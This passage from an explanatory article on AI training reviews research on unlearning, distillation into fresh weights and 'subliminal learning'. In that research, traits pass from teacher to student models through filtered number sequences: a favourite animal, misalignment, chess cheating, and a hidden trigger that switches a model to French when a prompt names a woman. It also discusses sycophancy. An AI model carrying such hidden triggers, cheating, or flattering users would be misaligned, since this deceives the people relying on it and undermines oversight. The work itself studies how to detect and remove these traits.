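One advantage of preference training over deletion is that a good preference pair includes the behaviour that should replace the unwanted one. For example, the rejected answer might accept the Great Wall myth while the preferred answer corrects it.

### Training a fresh network

Removing a behaviour from a finished model is harder than suppressing it, because the network keeps whatever earlier training built. Lee, Foote and colleagues showed this in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025). They pretrained one small model on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean, and a second model, called the oracle, on the English alone. The oracle represents perfect removal of Korean.

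They then trained the bilingual model to match the oracle's next-token probabilities on both English and Korean text until the two were almost indistinguishable. Finally, they trained both models on Korean for up to 500 steps, and the formerly bilingual model relearned it much faster than the oracle learned it. The same happened with models that had learned multiplication and division as well as addition and subtraction.

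This matters for preference training, which also judges a model by its outputs. The model here was trained on a perfect target for every token, which gives far more information than a preference label, yet the old skill was still easy to restore. So even a nearly exact match to a clean model's behaviour does not show that the skill has been removed.

When Lee and colleagues trained a student with random initial weights on the same oracle's outputs, it did much better, relearning Korean about as slowly as the oracle did. Training one model to imitate another's outputs is called distillation, and developers already use it to make smaller, cheaper models.

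In practice no oracle exists, so the researchers replaced it with models in which standard unlearning methods had suppressed the skill. The fresh students again relearned the skill more slowly than their teachers, in some cases almost as slowly as a model trained on filtered data. The results were weaker when the unlearning had damaged useful skills or left more of the unwanted one. A student can avoid picking up abilities that its teacher no longer shows, but it will copy any that still appear in the teacher's outputs.

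#### Paying for part of a new model

Training a student from scratch costs about as much as pretraining. Lee and colleagues therefore tried damaging the suppressed model instead of discarding it:

student's initial weights = (1 − a) × suppressed model's weights + a × random noise

The method damages a copy of the suppressed model, then trains the copy to behave like the suppressed model. The parameter a sets the amount of damage, from 0, which leaves the copy unchanged, to 1, which leaves nothing of the old weights. As a increased, the trained copy relearned the suppressed behaviour more slowly, but repairing the damage took longer. At its strongest setting, the method matched the robustness of retraining on perfectly filtered data with 60% to 80% of the computing power, and it required labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data.

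The method worked less well on a more realistic task. When Lee and colleagues used it to remove weapons-related knowledge from Gemma 2 2B, it slowed relearning but lowered the model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, by almost five percentage points. Other methods had a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues attribute the weaker results to too little repair, since they used only 0.015% as much text as Gemma's original pretraining did.

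All these experiments removed skills or knowledge. For a disposition such as sycophancy, the teacher's remaining bad behaviour would matter more. The model in the earlier example rarely agrees with mistakes in short questions but often gives in during long conversations. A fresh student trained on both kinds of text from this model would learn both habits. If the training text contains no long conversations, it doesn't determine how the student behaves in them. Distillation could remove leftovers that never affect the teacher's outputs, but it can't repair the teacher's training where it failed to carry over to other contexts.

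### Traits that pass from teacher to student

Distillation may also pass on traits that no one can see in the data. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) instructed a model to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They removed everything except the numbers and fine-tuned the original model on them. It then named owls as its favourite animal much more often. Misalignment spread in the same way, even through correct mathematical reasoning that had passed a filter for bad content.

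This is compatible with Lee and colleagues' result because the starting weights differ. Cloud and colleagues prove that if teacher and student begin with the same weights, a small enough training step on the teacher's outputs moves the student towards the teacher, whatever the outputs are about. The proof doesn't cover a student with fresh weights. In their experiments, number sequences from a GPT-4.1 nano teacher affected a GPT-4.1 nano student but not a Qwen 2.5 student. The later journal version, *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* (2026), adds that base models which behave alike can also pass on traits.

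Another difference is that the teacher model that preferred owls showed this preference openly, whereas Lee and colleagues' teachers had stopped showing the skill before they were used to train students.

Starting a student model from fresh weights reduces the risk that it will pick up the teacher's dispositions, but doesn't eliminate it. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) gave small Pythia models a favourite animal and varied what the teacher and student had in common. When their initial weights and pretraining were identical, 97% of students ended up with a stronger preference than any student in the control group, and the median gain among them was 35 percentage points. When the initial weights and the order of the pretraining data both differed, 19% did, and the median gain among them was 0.8 points, though one gained 61.

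Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) found that it depended on the size of the adapter and disappeared when all the weights were trained. It also depended on the prompt. In one setting, a student mentioned wolves in 9% of its answers before training. After training, it mentioned them in 50% of its answers when given the system prompt used in training, but in only 13% without a system prompt. However, Tang and colleagues did find transfer when they trained all the weights of a small Pythia model.

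The effect extends beyond favourite animals. Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Owls*, trained a teacher to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. A student with the same base model, trained only on the teacher's numbers, answered in French for 23.5% of such prompts and never for prompts with men's names. In another experiment, training on numbers from a teacher that cheated at chess raised the student's rate of attempted cheating from 11% to 58%. Conditional habits like these are the ones an ordinary test of the teacher is most likely to miss.

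Traits can also pass to a student model through the visible content of its teacher's answers, even when the student starts from a new set of weights. Google DeepMind's team argues that this happened with Flash, because Flash and its teacher, Gemini 3.1 Pro, began from different weights. A developer who wants a student without the trait therefore needs a teacher without it as well as fresh weights.

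### Choosing a method

| Method | Best result | Main cost | Known weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter pretraining data | Knowledge stayed out through 10,000 steps of retraining | A new pretraining run | Dispositions, and facts supplied in a prompt |
| Add good examples before SFT | Misaligned choices after post-training fell from 35% to 13% | Two to four points on capability tests | Later training on harmful advice |
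| Replace SFT answers | Two of three traits largely disappeared | Answers from a model without the trait | Traits with many sources in the data |
| Distil into fresh weights | Relearning was about as slow as in a model that never had the skill | Up to a full pretraining run | Any bad behaviour the teacher still shows |

Preference training is the natural choice for changing how often a model does something it can already do or not do, such as correcting a user. It can do this reliably if the answers in each pair differ in that behaviour, the model or the dataset supplies examples of the better behaviour, and the prompts cover the situations where the behaviour matters. Varied prompts helped RLHF correct misbehaviour that remained after training on chat prompts alone. If the developer controls the model and can retrain it when a problem appears, suppressing the behaviour may be enough.

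Intervening earlier makes more sense when the model must lack some knowledge altogether, or when other people will be able to fine-tune it. It also helps when nobody can list the situations in which a disposition will matter, since preference data can't cover situations that its developers didn't foresee. Training on good examples before SFT could then give the model a better default. If a habit came from the SFT answers, it is usually best to replace those answers, as the Gemini comparison suggests, because preference training would otherwise have to work against them.

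### What would justify saying "removed"

A developer should first look for the behaviour in contexts unlike those of training. For sycophancy, this includes long conversations, other languages, tasks where the model acts instead of only answering, and replies that already begin by agreeing. If 3,000 independent samples show no sycophancy, the true rate is very likely below 0.1% for the kind of prompt sampled. If those prompts were all short questions, the rate could still be higher by the thirtieth message of a conversation.

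The next step is to test whether the behaviour returns when the model is trained further, both on harmless data and on examples of the old behaviour. Lee and colleagues try several learning rates and report the fastest relearning, a sensible precaution because a badly chosen rate can make any model look robust. If the behaviour came from SFT, a developer can make the comparison model, which never had it, by repeating SFT with different answers. If it came from pretraining, the comparison requires another base model, so small families of models like those of Tice and colleagues may be the only affordable way to test a method before using it at full scale.

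Internal measurements can help show whether a behaviour was removed or only suppressed. If a small push along one direction in the hidden vectors brings the behaviour back, and the same push has no effect on the comparison model, the behaviour is probably still there. Finding no such direction is weaker evidence that the behaviour was removed, because the researchers may have looked in the wrong place.

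Passing all these tests shows that a behaviour has been removed only up to the amount of training and the range of contexts that the developer tried. O'Brien and colleagues report their result this way, giving the number of steps and tokens. They also point out that 10,000 steps is not very much, because anyone who can run 100 steps of fine-tuning can probably run thousands more. They expect good training data to be harder to get than compute, since the dataset and tests they used cost more than $200,000 to make.
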